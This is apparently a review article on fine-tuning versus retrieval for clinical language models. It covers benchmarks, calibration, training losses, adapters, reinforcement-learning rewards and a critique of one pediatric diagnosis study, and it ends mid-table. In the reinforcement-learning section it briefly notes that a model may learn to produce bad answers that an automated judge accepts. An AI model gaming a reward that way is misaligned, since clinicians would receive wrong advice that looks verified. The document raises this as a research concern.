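# Fine-tuning language models on clinical cases versus retrieval: effects on accuracy, errors and safety

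## General language models, medical adaptation and clinical reliability

A general-purpose language model is trained on broad text and tuned as an assistant for all subjects, with no special attention to medicine. People usually adapt such a model for clinical questions in one of two ways. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a chosen data set. This may be a curated case set, meaning clinical scenarios with reference answers that people selected or wrote for the purpose. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. For each question, software finds passages in a collection of medical documents and gives them to the model with the question. A hybrid system is a fine-tuned model that also receives retrieved passages.

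Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, searched three databases up to May 2026 and included 35 studies: 17 on retrieval, 7 on fine-tuning and 11 on a hybrid of the two. Most studies reported gains, but the reviewers rated 25 of the 35 at high risk of bias, mainly because few tested a system on external patient data or checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy. The lack of such tests makes it harder to settle the main open question about fine-tuning, which is whether training on medical cases makes a model right more often or mainly changes the kinds of errors it makes.

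### Weights, training and prompts

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Each computation uses billions of stored numbers called weights. When the model lists a drug's side effects, it does so because its weights make those words probable after a question about the drug. It has no separate table of drugs or diseases.

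Pretraining sets a language model's weights by comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually came next in existing text, then shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) worked with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, pretrained on 780 billion tokens of webpages, Wikipedia articles, source code, social media conversations, news and books. Nobody had to add medical text on purpose, because the web already contains a great deal of it.

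A pretrained model continues text and is not very good at answering questions. Assistant training fixes this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on ratings of its own responses. This can help a lot even on medical tests. Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-trained version of PaLM, beat plain PaLM by more than 30% on one biomedical question set at the smallest model size, although its instruction training was not specifically medical. So some apparent gaps in a model's medical knowledge are failures to use knowledge its weights already hold.

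The prompt is everything the model receives when it answers, including the question, any instructions, earlier conversation and pasted documents. It affects only that answer and does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while retrieval adds material to the prompt.

### One patient question in three systems

In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman with poor kidney function takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has a bladder infection. Her doctor asks whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, is safe for her. It is risky because it slows the breakdown of warfarin and can cause bleeding. Nitrofurantoin, an obvious alternative, is also a poor choice if her kidney function is low enough. A good answer should mention both problems, even though the doctor asked about only one antibiotic.

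A general-purpose model answers the doctor's question using only its weights. Drug labels, textbooks and patient forums all describe the warfarin interaction, so the model very likely learned it in pretraining, and a strong model will name it. It is less certain to mention nitrofurantoin and the kidneys. The doctor cannot trace the answer to its source text, and if official advice changed after pretraining ended, the weights still reflect the old advice.

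Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its pharmacists' cases, each with a reference answer that the model learns to reproduce (supervised fine-tuning). The hospital may train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the original weights frozen. Either way, the medical content enters the model before the doctor asks anything. If a few dozen of the cases involve warfarin and antibiotics, the model will probably mention the interaction and the kidneys in the way the pharmacists do. If none does, the answer still rests on pretraining but takes on the pharmacists' format and tone, so it may read like an expert's note whether or not its content has improved.

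With retrieval, software searches the hospital's antibiotic guideline and a set of drug labels when the doctor asks a question, then adds the best-matching passages to the prompt of the unchanged model. The doctor can check those passages, and the hospital can update the system by replacing a document. The weak point is the search, because a query about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole should find the warning about warfarin but could easily miss the page on nitrofurantoin and kidney function if the doctor never mentioned nitrofurantoin. The model must also interpret the retrieved passages correctly, which depends on its weights.

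### The main tests

Most published comparisons of such systems use a handful of public question sets.

- MedQA contains questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each describes a patient and asks for, say, the likeliest diagnosis or the next step, with four or five options. The test set has 1,273 questions. The usual reference points are 60% for a pass and 87% for human experts.
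- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Most ask for a single fact. The expert reference is 90%.
- PubMedQA supplies the abstract of a study and asks for a yes, no or maybe to the study's research question. Because the evidence is already in the prompt, it tests reading more than recall. A single human rater scored 78%.
- Published case challenges are difficult cases for which the model has to write its own list of possible diagnoses, with no options to choose from. In one such test that Patel and colleagues cite, GPT-4's list included the final diagnosis in 64% of cases and put it first in 39%.
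- HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, which graders score against criteria that physicians wrote. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries took part in its development, and models' worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages.

### From Med-PaLM to the models of 2026

Early medical models were small and learned from medical text alone. BioMedLM, which its developers trained on the PubMed literature, scored 50.3% on MedQA in December 2022, according to the review *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. In the same month, Google reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a far larger general-purpose model with no medical fine-tuning. Clinicians judged many of Flan-PaLM's longer answers inadequate, so Google built Med-PaLM by training a short string of numbers that precedes every prompt, with all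 of Flan-PaLM's weights frozen. Med-PaLM, the best-known early medical model, was therefore not fine-tuned in the strict sense. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the newer PaLM 2 on exam questions and a few dozen consumer questions to make its successor, Med-PaLM 2. A version that they trained on MedQA alone reached 86.5%. Within weeks, researchers reported 86.1% for GPT-4-base, which had no medical tuning. That comparison favors Med-PaLM 2, because GPT-4-base used only a prompt with five worked examples. With a prompt of that kind, the main version of Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%, and it needed dozens of sampled answers per question to reach 85.4%.

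Open medical models, whose weights anyone can download, followed. Meditron-70B scored 70.2% in November 2023. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) then introduced MedGemma in two sizes, 4 billion and 27 billion weights, both built from the general-purpose Gemma 3. Gemma 3 is also public, so comparing MedGemma with it shows the effect of the medical training, whereas comparing Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 mixes that effect with every other difference between the two companies' models.

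General-purpose models kept improving in the meantime. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports MedQA scores of 85.3% for MedGemma 27B and 95.1% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues) reported 96.9% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 96.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at a low reasoning setting and without retrieval. Scores on the other sets have risen less. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models. The best scores were 83.8% on MedMCQA, still below the expert figure, and 81.6% on PubMedQA, where GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023.

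The exam format also inflates accuracy scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because some questions have no definite answer without the options. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. Such questions alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 31 points, however. The two MedGemma models had the largest drops, which could mean that medical training makes a model rely more on the options. This interpretation is uncertain because Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed MedGemma through an outside service and measured 85.6% on MedQA for the 4-billion-weight version, while Google reports 64.4%. A difference in prompts, or in what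 the service was actually running, might explain this 21-point gap, which is too large to be due to chance.

### The parts of clinical reliability

Several general-purpose models score above 95% on MedQA, which leaves little room to distinguish one system from another. The benchmark has also never tested most of what a doctor needs from an answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference, so in the warfarin case it measures only whether the system steered the doctor away from the risky antibiotic.

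An answer can do that and still contain a hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact that is false or that neither the patient's data nor medical evidence supports. For example, the model might quote a recent clotting test that the woman never had. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use a wider definition that includes any misleading medical content. They had physicians mark up model answers about published case records, and one of the errors was an inaccurate report of an "irregular pulse" among a patient's emergency department findings. A multiple-choice test cannot detect such an error.

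Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Freyer and colleagues also tested "decision models", which return one of the given options with a probability and write no text. For two of them, JEV and Solar Decide, the answers given a probability of at least 0.90 had an average probability of about 0.98. JEV was right on 98.3% of those answers and Solar Decide on 89.2%. A clinic that accepted Solar Decide's answers above that threshold without review would therefore get roughly one wrong answer in nine.

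A model is stable if its answer stays the same when someone words the same case differently, for instance with the brand name "Coumadin" in place of warfarin, or with the kidney trouble at the end instead of the start. Direct tests of stability are less common than accuracy tests, but there are indirect signs that wording matters. Google notes that changes to its prompts sometimes shifted MedGemma's scores significantly. Llama 4 Maverick, an open general-purpose model, scored 89.9% on the MedQA test set for Nananukul and Kejriwal and 83.8% on the same questions for Freyer and colleagues, who asked for the answer letter alone. These are differences in instructions and set-up, so they are not firm evidence of how models respond to changes in the patient's story.

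Safe refusal and referral covers what a system does when it should not simply answer the question. If a patient asking about antibiotics mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut, the system should send them to emergency care before discussing the antibiotics. A system can fail by giving dangerous help, measured by the unsafe response rate (the share of high-risk questions that get an answer judged harmful), or by refusing reasonable questions. A milder form of referral is to pass uncertain cases to a person. The Med-PaLM group sampled 41 answers from Flan-PaLM to each MedQA question and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. When the system withheld the least certain 45% of its answers, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with 67.6% for the model's best result on the full set.

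The last consideration is performance at a new hospital, where patients, record formats and local drug choices all differ. Researchers check this by external validation, a test on patients or cases from a source they did not use in development. One system that Patel and colleagues reviewed distinguished strokes from other conditions with 99.0% accuracy at its home site, but with 95.5% and 79.1% accuracy in two outside groups of patients.

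A single accuracy score can hide changes in all of these, and even in which questions a system gets right. JEV and another decision model, Luna Decisions, answered 1,124 and 1,134 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, a difference well within chance, but on 130 questions only one of them was right. Two hospitals that saw no difference in accuracy could therefore choose different models and put different patients at risk.

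Medical adaptation can also improve some aspects of reliability while worsening others. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians rate answers from Flan-PaLM and its medically adapted version, Med-PaLM, to 140 consumer health questions. The share of answers that left out important information fell from 47.6% with Flan-PaLM to 15.3% with Med-PaLM, and the share that could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.9%. But the share with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. Med-PaLM probably wrote longer answers, which omit less but leave more room for error. Because only one clinician rated each answer, the small rise could be noise, but the fall in omissions is far too large to be explained that way.

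*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compares MedGemma 27B with its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, on eight years of the Spanish residency examination. MedGemma was 2.3 points less accurate, but it was also less confident, and its confidence matched its results slightly better. All four models tested were badly overconfident, with average confidence between 0.91 and 0.99 and accuracy between 0.62 and 0.76.

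## Training a model on curated clinical cases

The hospital in the warfarin example had 5,000 cases from its own pharmacists to train on. Most developers have to collect cases from elsewhere. Each source gives a distorted picture of medicine in its own way, and a model fine-tuned on its cases learns those distortions.

### Where cases come from

Exam vignettes are the easiest cases to obtain. MedQA alone has 12,723 in its training and test sets combined, each with an agreed answer. But exam writers include every finding the student needs, leave out most irrelevant details and make sure one option is correct. Real patients sometimes forget to mention drugs they take, and some never get a diagnosis.

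Published case reports describe real patients in more detail than exam questions do. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) built a training set from the reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and its cases are on average 2.5 times as long as MedQA questions. Doctors usually write up a patient because the disease was rare or hard to recognize, so common illnesses are scarce in these reports. The writer also knows how the case ended, and this probably influences which findings they include. The model sees the whole case at once, whereas a doctor orders tests one after another and revises the diagnosis as results arrive.

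Hospital records cover ordinary patients and local practice, but they contain only what clinicians wrote down, and the recorded diagnosis may be an uncorrected first guess. Privacy concerns also make the records hard to share, so a model often learns from a single institution.

Online exchanges between patients and doctors are plentiful, and the questions are in patients' own words. The best-known collection, HealthCareMagic-100k, has about 100,000 questions and replies from a consultation website where doctors answered without examining anyone. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to rate the risk of every reply from 1 to 5. Only 27.68% of the replies got a 1 or 2, the relatively safe scores. The exact share could be off because a model did the rating, but rating errors alone seem unlikely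 to explain a result this poor.

Questions and answers that experts write for training avoid most of these problems, but they take a lot of expert time. Four physicians who checked cases for Wu and colleagues spent 10 to 20 minutes on each. At that rate, checking all 14,489 cases in the collection would take 2,400 to 4,800 hours, and writing a case presumably takes longer than checking one. Expert-written sets therefore tend to be small, such as the few dozen consumer questions in Med-PaLM 2's training data.

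The cheap alternative is to have a stronger model write the cases, or the reasoning that leads to each answer. The trained model then picks up the stronger model's habits, even when every answer is correct. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed this in mathematics in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with the right final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged 50.5% on five mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss solutions and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek ones. DeepSeek's solutions often jump to a new idea before finishing the last, and models trained on them did the same. Model-written clinical reasoning probably has similar effects, which a check of the final diagnosis would miss.

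### From a published report to a training record

Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 case reports and kept the 28,313 that contain the word "differential", which suggests that the writer discusses competing diagnoses. A language model, o4-mini, then turned each report into a question, cutting the text off before it reveals the diagnosis. The same model scored the reports on criteria clinicians had developed, such as how thoroughly the report presents the patient and whether it considers at least two plausible alternatives. Filtering on these scores left 19,428 reports. A model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each question with its source article, and the researchers dropped every flagged case, which left 14,489.

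Clinicians were involved only at the end, when the four physicians reviewed 100 random cases. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases and judged the reasoning faithful and relevant in 93%. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the article and could reasonably be inferred from the question. If the remaining 8% is typical, more than 1,100 cases in the collection have a diagnosis that is unfaithful or does not follow from the findings. Training on such cases teaches the model to name a disease confidently on too little evidence, and checking the accuracy of the labels would not reveal the problem.

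Developers also have to remove duplicates and anything that overlaps with the test questions. Searching for identical text misses some overlap, since two reports can describe the same patient and a hospital patient can return many times. Developers therefore usually look for long shared word sequences and split the data by patient instead of by visit. Wu and colleagues set aside 897 cases for testing and kept all case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), their second test set, out of the training data. These steps do not remove test cases from the pretraining data, which may include them along with their diagnoses because open-access reports have been on the web for years. Recent cases are safer, and more than 500 in the collection date from 2025.

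The last step is formatting. The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the common layout as an instruction, an input and an output. Radiology-GPT, for example, was trained on records with a scan's findings as the input and the radiologist's conclusion as the output.

Suppose the pharmacist's note on the woman with the bladder infection reads "72F UTI, on warf, eGFR 25. TMP-SMX? No, INR. Not nitro. Cefalexin, adjust dose, INR day 4." As a training record, it might become:

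| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the doctor's question about this patient's medicines. |
| Input | Woman, 72, with a bladder infection. Takes warfarin. Kidney filtration rate 25 mL/min. Is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole safe? |
| Output | Avoid it, because it slows the breakdown of warfarin and can cause bleeding. Nitrofurantoin is also unsuitable with this kidney function. Consider cefalexin at a reduced dose if the urine culture supports it, and check her clotting on day 4. |

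The person who writes the record makes medical decisions, because the reasons in the output are not in the note and the writer has to supply them. If the kidney result were missing from the input, the output would mention a fact the model couldn't know, and many records like that would train it to make up test results. If the input included a later clotting problem, the model could take the answer from there.

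Wu and colleagues also had to reformat each report's reasoning, which they had extracted as a numbered list. To turn the lists into continuous prose, they used the same model they were about to train and instructed it to add nothing. A stronger model would have written better prose, but it might have introduced medical claims of its own into the data.

### The cross-entropy loss

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as pretraining, except that the tokens to predict are those of the reference answer. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the model predicted them. For a question $x$ and a reference answer with $d$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_d$, it is

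$$\ell = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}).$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the summed loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training usually passes through the whole set several times (three times in both Wu et al. and Shi et al.).

Two features of this formula matter for medicine. First, the model always predicts the next token from the reference answer's earlier tokens, never from its own, so training doesn't teach it to recover from a wrong start. Second, all tokens carry equal weight, whatever they mean. If the reference has "myocardial infarction" and the model would have written "heart attack", the loss is the same as if it would have written the wrong disease, provided the reference tokens have the same probability.

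### Adapters and the formula W + BA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing power. Wu and colleagues used eight data-center graphics processors for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The model then computes with

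$$W' = W + BA.$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the original. Developers normally set $B$ to zero at the start, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes $B$. Many versions also multiply $BA$ by a scaling factor. Shi and colleagues used rank 16 with a factor of 1, and their run on Llama-3.1-8B, including the selection of training examples, took 7.3 hours on one graphics card.

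The drawback is that $BA$ can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. This is probably enough to teach a format or a narrow task, but it is less clear whether it is enough for a large body of new medical facts. The one direct comparison on MedQA is in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 46.4% with full fine-tuning and 46.7% with an adapter, which is no real difference. Adapters were the standard method of fine-tuning in the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed.

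### How much of the loss is wording

Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that a reference answer has 100 tokens. Four of them name the diagnosis, and the model gives each a probability of 0.10. Another 36 depend on the writer's choices of tone, length and layout, such as whether to open with a summary, and have a probability of 0.30 each. The other 60 are easy to predict, like the second half of a long word, and have a probability of 0.95 each.

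| Tokens | Loss at the start | After learning only the wording | After learning only the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 diagnosis tokens | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 36 style tokens | 43.3 | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| 60 automatic tokens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total | 55.6 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

In the third column, the probability of each style token has risen to 0.60 and the loss has fallen by 45%, but the model is no better at diagnosis. In the last column, the model predicts the right diagnosis with certainty, but the loss has fallen by only 17%. A developer who compared only the losses would therefore choose the model that is no better at diagnosis.

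Style is easy to learn, but a model may still be learning it late in training. Li and colleagues tracked the loss of individual tokens while training Qwen3-8B on the DeepSeek solutions. About 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. Most of the tokens that were still hard to predict were words like "Perhaps", "Now" and "Another", which mark a turn in the argument, rather than the steps of the calculation. These words determine where the reasoning goes next, but they are part of the manner of reasoning, which the student models did inherit.

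Ruan and colleagues tested which tokens decide whether an answer is right. They took a correct solution to a mathematics problem, replaced one token with each of the model's next most likely choices in turn, and let the model finish the solution. If every replacement led to a wrong final answer, they counted the token as critical. Across five models, 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens were critical, so the count of four in the example above is somewhat low but of the right order. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than 80% of the critical tokens were numbers, so the share of critical tokens could well be different in clinical text.

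Fine-tuning on the critical tokens alone, ignoring the loss on all others, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA from 46.4% to 49.8% with full fine-tuning and from 46.7% to 47.6% with an adapter. This would suggest that training on the wording lowers accuracy, but the larger gain is only about 43 questions on the standard test set, which is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the smaller gain is well within it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect token by token on free-text clinical answers, where wording should matter most.

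Wu and colleagues show how Llama-3.1-8B answered one case before and after fine-tuning. The patient, who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, developed psychosis. The original model gave the diagnosis "post-liver-transplant psychosis". The fine-tuned version wrote "We first considered acute graft rejection", went through the alternatives one by one and arrived at schizophrenia, the diagnosis in the report. It had also started to write as "we", in the style of a case report.

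### Reinforcement learning on cases

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of wording by scoring the finished answer, so a change in tone matters only if it changes the score. The model writes its own answers to a case, software gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-reward answers more probable. In a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the software compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same case. If two answers out of eight name the right disease and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the two right answers with a strength of 0.75 and discourages the other six with a strength of 0.25 (some versions rescale these numbers).

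Reward designs vary considerably. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (2025) describes a diagnostic model that received a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for an answer with no reasoning before it, with another language model as the judge. Under this scheme, a wrong diagnosis with reasoning earns more than a correct one without. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a medical model trained on 16,000 diagnosis items, among other tasks. Its developers converted diagnoses to standard disease codes so that software could compare them, and medical experts reviewed any label that disagreed with a strong model's answer. The report describes substantial improvements over the baseline after this stage. However, the developers used their own test sets, one of which measures disease diagnosis, the skill they had rewarded, so the result probably overstates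 the gain in everyday use.

Diagnosis in practice produces a ranked list, and *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a reward for that. If the true disease is in position $i$ of a list of $n$, the reward is

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}},$$

and it is zero if the disease is missing. The constant $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward falls. With $\tau = 1$ and a list of three, the true disease earns 0.67 in first place, 0.24 in second and 0.09 in third. A list with only the right disease earns 1, so the formula also discourages padding.

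A rubric written by physicians can score more than the diagnosis. For the warfarin case, it might give 5 points for the warning about bleeding, 4 for ruling out nitrofurantoin and 2 for a clotting check, and subtract 6 for an invented test result. An answer with the warning, the clotting check and an invented result would earn 1 point out of 11. A reward based only on the final recommendation would give the same answer full marks.

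*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding only the outcome can reinforce a procedure that happens to reach the right answer but would fail if the case changed. This is the main weakness of the approach. For example, a model that had learned to advise against every antibiotic for anyone on warfarin would do well on a case where the antibiotic should be avoided. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), which covers which scan to order for a patient, tries to fix this by multiplying a score for the reasoning by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with poor reasoning therefore gets a low reward, and a wrong answer gets none, however good the reasoning.

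The judge can also be wrong. A physician checked 89 decisions by the judge model that Wu and colleagues used to compare reasoning, and 84 were correct. That 6% error rate is low enough for measuring an average, but in reinforcement learning the judge scores the model's answers thousands of times, and the model may learn to give bad answers that the judge accepts.

Reinforcement learning is also limited by what the model already knows, because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. Llama-3.1-8B named the right disease at least once in ten attempts on just 33.2% of the test cases of Wu and colleagues. On the other two-thirds, all ten answers would be wrong and earn the same reward, so rewarding the final diagnosis would teach the model nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure rose to 47.9%, which is presumably one reason why developers often train on worked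 answers before using reinforcement learning. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), uses this two-stage design. Its developers first used a verifier to guide the search for good reasoning, and then used the verifier's judgments as rewards.

### How many cases developers used

The sizes of training sets differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, even within the review by Patel and colleagues.

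| Training data | Model | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 electrocardiograms | GPT-4o | Detect a weakly pumping heart | 79.9% accuracy; 89.1% for a specialized image network | Patel and colleagues |
| 350 clinic visits | GPT-3 | List up to five diagnoses for a child | 87.3% accuracy; 91.3% for pediatricians | Patel and colleagues |
| 13,092 case reports | Llama-3.1-8B | Name the diagnosis | 27.8% accuracy; 16.1% before fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues |
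| 274,348 biobank participants | Llama 3.1-70B | Predict major depression | 0.892 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Patel and colleagues |

Patel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred well-chosen examples were often enough to specialize a model for a single clinical task. By contrast, Vahdati and colleagues mention an adapter for a 70-billion-weight Llama model that was trained on 6.5 million reports to write radiologists' conclusions. It is plausible that a few hundred examples are enough for narrow tasks, where the model mostly has to learn which output is wanted. But the studies behind this conclusion rarely varied only the number of cases, so they show that models trained on a few hundred cases can score well, but not whether more cases would have improved the scores.

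The case-report row is the most informative of the four because only it includes the result before fine-tuning. The gain of 11.7 points is far too large to be due to chance. Llama also improved on the 302 NEJM cases, from 7.0% to 16.9%. OpenAI's o3, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 47.0% and 43.0% on the two sets without such fine-tuning.

What Llama learned is less clear. The share of the doctors' reasons that appeared in its own reasoning rose only from 45.1% to 48.5%, which could be noise. Llama may have become better at picking the kind of disease that gets into journals, and at naming it as journals do, without reasoning much more like a doctor. MedReason-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been fine-tuned on model-written medical reasoning, gained less from the case reports. Its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.3%, and only from 16.9% to 17.9% on the NEJM cases.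 So some of Llama's gain probably came from learning how to answer diagnostic questions in general, which MedReason had already learned. Qwen2.5-7B fits this explanation less well, because its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 24.9% and its share of the doctors' reasons rose from 32.4% to 48.6%.

### GPT-3 and the pediatricians

The 350-visit study often serves as evidence that a small set of cases can bring a model close to the level of doctors. In *Large Language Models for Pediatric Differential Diagnoses in Rural Health Care*, Mansoor, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used 500 visits from 2020 and 2021 by patients up to 18 years old. The visits came from a primary care organization in Central Louisiana that serves about 15,000 children, and the most common complaints were fever, cough, abdominal pain and rash. For each visit, they combined the complaint, symptoms and medical history into one text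 string. The output was a list of up to five possible diagnoses, taken from what the treating pediatrician had recorded at the time.

The researchers split the visits at random into 350 for training and 150 for testing, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model through OpenAI's service with ten passes through the training data. The model was right in 131 of the 150 test visits (87.3%), and five board-certified pediatricians were right in 137 (91.3%). The model's accuracy ranged from 86% to 89% across patient age groups. The difference between the model and the doctors had a P value of 0.47, and the researchers called the two comparable.

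That conclusion is too strong for 150 cases. The pediatricians scored 4 points higher, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the model could be anywhere from 11 points worse to 3 points better. The researchers planned on 500 cases to detect a 10-point gap, but this comparison used fewer than a third as many. The P value is also hard to reproduce. A standard chi-squared test on 131 and 137 out of 150 gives about 0.26, or 0.35 with the usual correction for small samples.

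Other numbers in the paper are inconsistent. The counts (128 true positives, 334 true negatives, 16 false positives and 22 false negatives) add up to 500, although the test set had 150 visits. They imply an accuracy of 92.4% and a specificity (the share of wrong diagnoses that the model correctly left out) of 95.4%, whereas the paper reports 87.3% and 90%. For rare diagnoses, the paper reports 16 correct out of 20 for the model and 17 out of 20 for the pediatricians. But the test set contained only 6 rare cases. The other 14 were in the training set, so the model had probably already seen most of the rare cases in this comparison, along with their answers.

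The preprint, *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of large language models* (Mansoor, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), has more discrepancies. The abstract dates the visits to 2023 and 2024, but the methods section dates them to 2020 and 2021. The split is given as 350 and 150 in one place and as 99 and 43 in another. Some of this could be careless editing. The published version corrected the dates and the split but kept the count of 500 results.

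It is also unclear how diagnoses were judged to be right. According to the published paper, the five pediatricians whose accuracy it reports also provided the reference diagnoses, but they could not have been wrong 13 times if their own diagnoses were the standard. The preprint mentions two independent pediatricians who checked each list for the final diagnosis, which would make more sense. That would be a lenient test, since a list of five possibilities for a feverish child will often include the right one.

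The published peer review identified some of the problems. In *Peer Review of “Large Language Models for Pediatric Differential Diagnoses”*, Saderi, Bender and colleagues (2025) noted that all the data came from a single organization and asked why the researchers had not used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews*, Mansoor, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) replied that GPT-3 was the most advanced version available during the study period, and they expanded their discussion of how much accuracy can drop at other organizations.

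The most important missing comparison is GPT-3's accuracy on the same 150 visits before fine-tuning. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 87.3% came from the 350 cases. Pretraining had already exposed GPT-3 to a lot of text about childhood fevers and rashes, and fine-tuning on the pediatricians' records may mainly have trained it to answer with a short list of diagnoses.

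## Performance on diseases and hospitals outside the training cases

Mansoor and colleagues tested their GPT-3 model on visits to the same Louisiana clinics, in the same two years, as its training visits. A hospital that adopts a fine-tuned model will also use it on new patients, some with diseases that the training cases cover and others with diseases that no training case mentions. If the model is used at another hospital, it will have to handle records that different people wrote in a different system. A model can handle one of these changes but fail at another.

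A lower score on new cases doesn't prove that the training failed to carry over, because the new cases may be harder. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 19 results from 15 studies that used public test sets. The models put the right disease first in 52.0% of cases on RareBench and in 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which has more diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. This 30-point gap is larger than any the reviewers found between types of system. The best evidence therefore compares a fine-tuned model with the general-purpose model it was built from, using the same new cases.

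### MINT and the diseases missing from its list

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, made such a comparison for rare genetic diseases. They started with Llama 3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model, and 6,522 patients from a database of genetic syndromes. The text for each patient gave age, sex, ethnicity and a list of features such as scoliosis or developmental delay. A separate model, which also took a photograph of the patient's face as input, ranked 528 diseases by likelihood. The preferred answer for training was that model's ten most likely diseases, with the true one moved to the top, and the rejected answer was its ten least likely.

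Their method, MINT, trains the language model to reproduce the preferred answer and to widen its lead over the rejected one. If an answer has probability $P$, its odds are $P/(1-P)$. With $r$ for the odds of the preferred answer divided by the odds of the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss of supervised fine-tuning and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison. The logarithm is 0.69 when the two answers have equal odds and about 0.10 when the preferred answer has ten times the odds of the other. Every disease that the model learns to prefer or reject comes from the list of 528.

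Wang and colleagues then tested the model on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes, written in prose from another source's structured patient records. The table gives the share of notes for which each version of Llama ranked the correct disease first.

| Version of Llama 3.2-3B | 72 diseases in the training set (1,638 notes) | 396 diseases not in the training set (4,342 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 11.3% |
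| Original with retrieval | 26.5% | 13.8% |
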